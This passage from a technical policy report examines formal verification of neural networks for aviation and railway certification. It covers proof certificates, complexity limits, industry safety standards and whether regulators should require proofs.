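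These figures were measured on 4,288 test samples for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the loads network, so an untested input could produce a larger difference. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the limit to future work, and note that EASA's objective for this step restricts verification to the test set, which may not be enough. An applicant can combine an exhaustive proof about the trained network with a sampled limit on the conversion, but until someone proves that limit for every input in the stated range, the result is strong statistical evidence about the deployed network, not a proof.

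People can also introduce errors. The code generators that Valot and colleagues tried did not support a type of layer in the weight estimator, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in another tool. They report that exported networks always needed some adjustment. A proof about the original file may not hold for the adjusted one. The simplest precaution is to run the verifier on the final file that the code generator uses.

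Specialised processors add another translation step. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) uses a chip design that multiplies 8-bit integers, adds up the products as 32-bit integers and truncates the results. A verifier has to include that truncation to analyse the function the chip computes. The design's original compiler transforms a network so heavily that engineers would struggle to trace the result back to the network, and the researchers consider it incompatible with aviation rules. They wrote a simpler compiler that stores the output of each step for inspection. So far they have run a small image classifier on simulators of the chip, not on an aircraft's computer.

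### Checking the proof instead of the prover

Unlike a counterexample, a verifier's answer of "proved" normally comes with nothing an outsider can check. Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* describes a remedy in which the tool also writes out its reasoning as a certificate, which a separate, much simpler program checks.

For the small network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), a certificate for f ≤ 1.5 could assume the opposite and derive a contradiction. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, where f = x₁ − x₂, it would list three statements for the checker to add up:

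- x₁ ≤ 1, from the allowed range of inputs
- −x₂ ≤ 0, also from the allowed range
- x₂ − x₁ < −1.5, from the assumption that f exceeds 1.5

The left side cancels to 0 and the right side sums to −0.5, which gives 0 < −0.5. This is false, so no input in this case violates the property. The other case works the same way with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. The verifier may have needed heuristics to find the right cases and statements to add. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are correct, which it can do in exact fractions, without rounding.

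For conventional software, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, concluded from a case study with Kind 2 that an applicant could feasibly qualify the checker instead of the model checker. This would help most at TQL-4, since a small checker is far easier to describe and verify in full than a solver with 100,000 lines of code. Updating the model checker would also be easier, because the qualified checker could stay the same.

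Isac, Barrett and colleagues later extended Marabou, the neural-network verifier that Boeing and Collins used, to write certificates of this kind (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). They obtained checkable proofs in almost all cases on collision-avoidance networks and reported only minimal overhead. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues then began work on a checker that is itself formally verified, which would make a bug in the checker much less likely too (*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2023).

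The low overhead applies to small networks. A certificate needs an entry for every case the verifier had to check, so a proof with ten million cases produces an enormous file, and the checker has to read all of it. Although a certificate makes a large proof easier to trust, it doesn't help the verifier find one.

An applicant could also run two independent verifiers and accept only the answers they agree on. Cofer raises this option for model checkers, but thinks at least one tool would probably still need qualification. Agreement is weaker evidence than a certificate, because both tools might ignore rounding or misread the same ambiguous ONNX file.

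If the verifier misreads the network, a checker that takes its equations from the verifier will approve a flawless proof about the wrong network. Kind 2 therefore produces a separate certificate to show that it translated its input faithfully. A checker for neural networks would need similar protection. It could, for example, read the weights and the property directly from the files in the certification record. The certificate would still apply only to the network in those files, so the applicant would also need a proved limit on how far the onboard version can differ from it.

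## Should certification rules require proof?

None of the main aviation and automotive documents has a general requirement to prove properties of a neural network. Standards for industrial plants and railways recommend formal proof more strongly, so they are the obvious precedent for anyone who wants aviation or car regulators to require it.

### How far other industries go

IEC 61508 is the general safety standard for programmable electronic systems, such as the controllers that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), better known as EN 50716, is the European standard for railway software. Both IEC 61508 and EN 50716 use four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to the most demanding, SIL 4, and both grade formal proof as a way to verify software. The IEC 61508 grades below come from Escher Technologies' *Embedded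 Software Development and Verification to IEC 61508 with Formal Methods*, a page by a company that sells proof tools:

| Grade of formal proof | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | None | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| EN 50716 (software components) | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Under EN 50716, a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why they chose the alternative. Omron, a maker of control equipment, describes a similar rule in the hardware part of IEC 61508. CENELEC also lists combinations of techniques that an assessor must accept. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, a developer can combine tests and a measure of code coverage with either formal proof or static analysis, which examines the code without running it. A company can therefore write the most critical railway software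 without a formal proof, though it still has to run tests.

MathWorks writes that EN 50716 raised formal methods to "highly recommended" at every SIL. Formal methods are one of ten software modelling techniques with that grade, and a developer has to choose only one of the ten, which could be a data flow diagram.

IEC 61508 assessors may expect developers to use formal methods at SIL 4. At that level, an assessment template from CASS (2023), a scheme for checking conformity with the standard, asks for evidence that developers used a formal method to specify the safety function. A formal specification gives a proof tool an exact statement to check the code against, but writing one doesn't prove that the code meets it. The template also lets developers run fewer tests on a software module where their proofs can replace particular test cases.

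IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024) adds guidance on proof, based on "assurance points". Each consists of two items, such as a specification and a program, and a mathematically provable property linking them. IEC warns that the full proof may be too complex for anyone to write out or for an assessor to check reliably. A small network and an exact requirement would form an assurance point. But IEC intends the guidance for software that follows a formal safety requirements specification, which a pedestrian detector doesn't have.

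EN 50716 grades machine learning "not recommended" at all four safety integrity levels, though a developer may still use it after recording the reasons. CENELEC argues that training data rarely represent every possible input, that nobody can confirm that the model "has learned the correct function", and that small changes to a picture can completely change the model's output. It also says that engineers can't supplement tests of a trained model with static analysis, because they can't see or analyse its structure. This last claim is too sweeping, because verifiers analyse a network's weights without running it and have proved properties of small networks this way.

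In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to *Railway Applications* that would keep the sentence and leave the grade unchanged. The amendment would add guidance on AI but no new technical requirements.

The EU's AI Act covers learned weights. Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but does not require proof. Levy and Perl object that the Act never defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. European standards bodies are drafting harmonised standards to fill in the detail. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, much as an organisation that follows an AMC is in aviation. Even if a harmonised standard named formal proof, companies could therefore still show compliance in other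 ways. Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own approval laws.

British nuclear operators justify their systems in safety cases, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the consultancy Adelard examined for ONR how regulation could safely allow AI. Adelard finds that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which limits what tests can achieve. It recommends that engineers assess the whole system before the AI component and carefully design the work of human supervisors. The report's summary does not mention formal proof. The report is advice to the regulator and does not bind operators.

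Outside aviation and cars, then, the strongest language about proof concerns program code, and even there a developer can choose another method.

### The case for a requirement

Supporters of requiring proof point to the limits of testing. No practical number of tests can show that a network meets the failure rates for levels A and B, and Christensen and colleagues argue that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. A proof covers every input in its stated region, including inputs nobody thought to test.

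Such proofs are already feasible for functions with a few numerical inputs, as the trials on collision avoidance show. Cofer of Collins and the NASA researchers who advised the FAA both see a role for formal methods in certification.

Advocates of "guaranteed safe" AI make a broader version of the argument. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-stakes AI supply a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably Safe Systems*, calling proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Both papers are concerned with far more capable systems than an altitude adviser.

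Julian and Kochenderfer's proof about whole aircraft encounters already combines a model of the surroundings, a specification and a verifier. The model describes how the pilot responds and how the other aircraft flies, the specification rules out near-collisions, and the verifier finds what advice the network could give. The result depends heavily on the assumed pilot response, so a rule requiring such proofs would also have to specify who decides whether the model of the surroundings is realistic.

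Regulators could address the weakness of testing alone without requiring proof. They could refuse to approve networks at the highest levels, as EASA does now, or accept a network behind a conventional monitor. Proof has an advantage over these options when the network itself must make the critical decision and engineers can state exactly what a safe decision is.

### Requirements that no one can state exactly

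Opponents reply that many safety requirements, such as finding every pedestrian, can't be stated exactly enough for a verifier to prove. According to CENELEC, machine learning is valuable precisely where people can't fully specify the requirements. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, concludes that AI methods differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers will need alternative safety arguments.

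This objection defeats a rule that requires proof for every network, but a narrower rule could require it only for networks whose requirements define an acceptable output for every input. The narrower rule would cover Collins's altitude network, because that network replaces an existing algorithm, but it would not cover a runway detector.

The narrower rule, however, gives applicants a reason to write vague requirements. An applicant who wrote "the network shall give suitable altitude advice" could avoid the proof required of a competitor who set a precise error limit. To prevent this, the regulator could define the rule's scope by the kind of function, for example by covering any network that replaces a table or a formula.

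### Proofs that look stronger than they are

A second worry is that people will mistake a local proof for a proof of safety. Suppose a rule required proof that slight noise never changes a pedestrian detector's answer. A network that always answers "no pedestrian" would pass for every image. Less extreme versions of the problem occur in practice. When Airbus trained networks to be provably stable, some became inaccurate.

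The choice of disturbance also matters. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, observe that most verification methods consider noise in individual pixels. Such noise can represent sensor errors, but not changes in brightness or scale across a whole image.

A better rule would count only the test images on which the network is correct and provably steady. If the network were correct on 930 of 1,000 images and a verifier proved it steady on 900 of those, the score would be 90%. The network that never detects a pedestrian would fail on every image containing one. The rule could also require steadiness under realistic disturbances, such as haze up to a stated density. Representative tests would still be needed, because the score would not guarantee anything about new images.

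### Should a rule name a method?

The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* makes the American industry's case for regulatory restraint. The association wants regulators to evaluate a model by its role in the whole system instead of regulating the model itself. It opposes higher safety requirements for AI than for conventional systems with the same risk, and wants new means of compliance only where existing ones leave a real gap. The FAA likewise doubts that one type of evidence can suit every application.

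A regulator could require the applicant to show that "for every input in the operating range, the output stays within these limits" without prescribing a technique. The applicant could then use a verifier, check every entry in a finite table, or add a few lines of conventional code that cut off any output beyond the limits. Adding the code often takes the least work, and it fits the association's preference for judging the whole system. However, the code can't prevent a wrong answer that lies within the limits, such as a left turn where only a right turn is safe.

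The association's point about equal treatment is harder to apply, because the same level of safety may require different evidence for networks and conventional software. DO-178C doesn't require proof for conventional software even at level A, so requiring it only for networks looks like a higher standard. But level A developers of conventional software must supply traceability and structural coverage, which provide little assurance for a network. If regulators asked both developers for the same documents, they would have much less reason to trust the network.

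### Are large networks out of reach?

Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, wrote in 2023 that formal verifiers were slow, limited to small networks, and unable to scale to real aerospace models. The tools have improved since then, and the 2026 verifier competition included local problems for an image classifier with 138 million weights. The objection still holds for global properties of camera networks.

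Levy and Perl make the stronger claim, based on complexity theory, that verification is intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. They reach this conclusion because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a fast method for every network would also give a fast method for thousands of other hard problems.

The hardness result itself is easy to reproduce. In the logic problem 3-SAT, each variable is true (1) or false (0), and each clause lists three conditions of which at least one must hold. The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. For the clause "a or b or not c", a network can compute

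1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

This is 0 if the clause fails (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 1 for every other choice of true and false. A second kind of term forces each input x to be exactly 0 or 1:

2 · ReLU(x − 0.5) + 2 · ReLU(0.5 − x)

For x between 0 and 1, this term reaches its maximum of 1 only at x = 0 and x = 1. With m clauses and n variables, the sum F of all these terms can reach m + n only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The property "F stays below m + n for every input from 0 to 1" is therefore true exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

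The argument relies on a network that no one would put in an aircraft. It shows that some networks are hard to verify, but it doesn't establish a size at which verification becomes hard, so Levy and Perl's limit of a few thousand neurons doesn't follow. A particular network can be much easier to verify than the worst case, or still too hard for today's tools, and engineers have to run a verifier to find out.

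The number of inputs can matter more than the number of neurons. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable on–off combinations. If it has two inputs and one hidden layer, however, each ReLU switches along a straight line across the input square. Three hundred lines can divide a square into at most 45,151 pieces, so no more than 45,151 combinations can occur. For *d* inputs and *N* ReLUs in one layer, the limit is

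C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. For 300 ReLUs it gives:

| Inputs | Most combinations that can occur |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 5 | About 20 billion |
| 216, as in Airbus's stress predictor | Practically all 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Further layers can divide each piece again, so deep networks have higher limits, but for a fixed number of inputs and layers, the limit grows as a power of the network's width, not exponentially. Christensen and colleagues write that the computation required by the verifier Reluplex grows exponentially with network size. This describes how one algorithm behaves on difficult problems and doesn't necessarily hold for other methods or networks.

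The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, supported the claim that the worst cases need exponential time, because the construction above extends such a limit to networks. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, so arguments against mandatory proof can no longer rely on it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes the result and its machine-checked proof.

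The refutation doesn't make verifiers fast. To use a faster 3-SAT algorithm, a verifier would have to translate the network and its arithmetic into a logic problem, which could have far more variables than the network has ReLUs. Suppose 300 ReLUs became a million variables, and the algorithm needed 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables, which is less than exponential. The algorithm would take about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, compared with at most 2³⁰⁰ cases for plain case splitting.

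Whether P equals NP is also an open question. If they differ, as most researchers expect, no algorithm can verify every network in polynomial time. But a regulator would learn little from this about the particular network an applicant submits. The regulator could instead ask the applicant to show early in the project that a verifier can handle the planned design, and to choose a smaller network if it can't.

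### Could AI reduce the cost?

The effort needed to write proofs about program code has been falling quickly. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. By comparison, human experts needed 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating system kernel.

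Most of the work of proving code has traditionally been working out what each loop preserves and which intermediate facts connect the code to its specification. This required experts, but an AI can now do much of it. For a neural network, a verifier already searches for the proof automatically, so developers mainly need computing time to check the cases and effort to decide what to prove. An AI that writes proofs doesn't by itself reduce the number of cases. It might sometimes find a short argument that avoids them, such as the limit on how fast the small example network's output can change, but trained weights seldom have such a simple pattern.

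Claude sometimes patched a bug in a library before completing the proof. A patch to ordinary code usually affects a small part of the program, so most of the proof can remain valid. But retraining a network to correct it may change every weight, and then the verifier has to start again.

AI could still reduce the work of using proofs about networks as certification evidence. It could help prove that the inference code is correct, that the converted network stays close to the original, or that a small program for checking certificates never accepts a false one. An assessor would have to trust the proof checker but not the AI that wrote the proofs, and people would still have to confirm that the proved statement expresses the safety requirement.

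### Optional credit, or the price of levels A and B

A regulator could encourage proof without requiring it, as aviation authorities do for ordinary software under DO-333. It would publish which objectives a proof about a network can satisfy, what the verifier must demonstrate, and which tests the applicant may then omit. The omitted tests matter most to a company's budget, because a proof added to all the existing tests only adds expense. Airbus adopted unit proof because it replaced unit tests. Collins obtained the FAA's agreement for its altitude network without any reported proof, so a similar applicant has little reason to supply one now.

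Optional credit has few drawbacks at levels C and D, where failures are less severe and regulators already accept tests. It also fits the Aerospace Industries Association's advice to start with lower-risk uses and learn from them.

At levels A and B, however, EASA and the joint SAE–EUROCAE committee currently offer no route to certification for machine-learning components. A rule that accepted a component with an exhaustive proof would create a route and take nothing away from existing applicants. Such a rule could follow the railway standard, with the regulator listing approved combinations of evidence. One combination could be a global proof of the safety properties, tests of the complete system, and a proved limit on the difference between the analysed network and the one on board. Another could replace the global proof with a verified monitor and fallback.

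A proof requirement could be too easy to meet. An applicant might prove a few easy properties, such as "the output is never negative", and claim level A for the whole function. The regulator would have to require that the properties cover every hazardous failure of the network, and no verifier can judge whether they do. DO-333 already requires a similar completeness argument from anyone who replaces structural coverage with proof.

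A proof requirement could be impossible for a camera network to meet, but that wouldn't necessarily exclude cameras from critical functions. Durand and colleagues describe a vision-based landing system in which the network's output passes through conventional safety layers and never controls the aircraft directly. In their illustrative hazard analysis, a wrong position for the aircraft is hazardous, but failing to detect the runway is only a level C failure, with a limit of one in 10,000 approaches. About 30,000 independent, representative approaches without a miss would support that limit. The design works only if the conventional layers can recognise a wrong position without relying on the same network.
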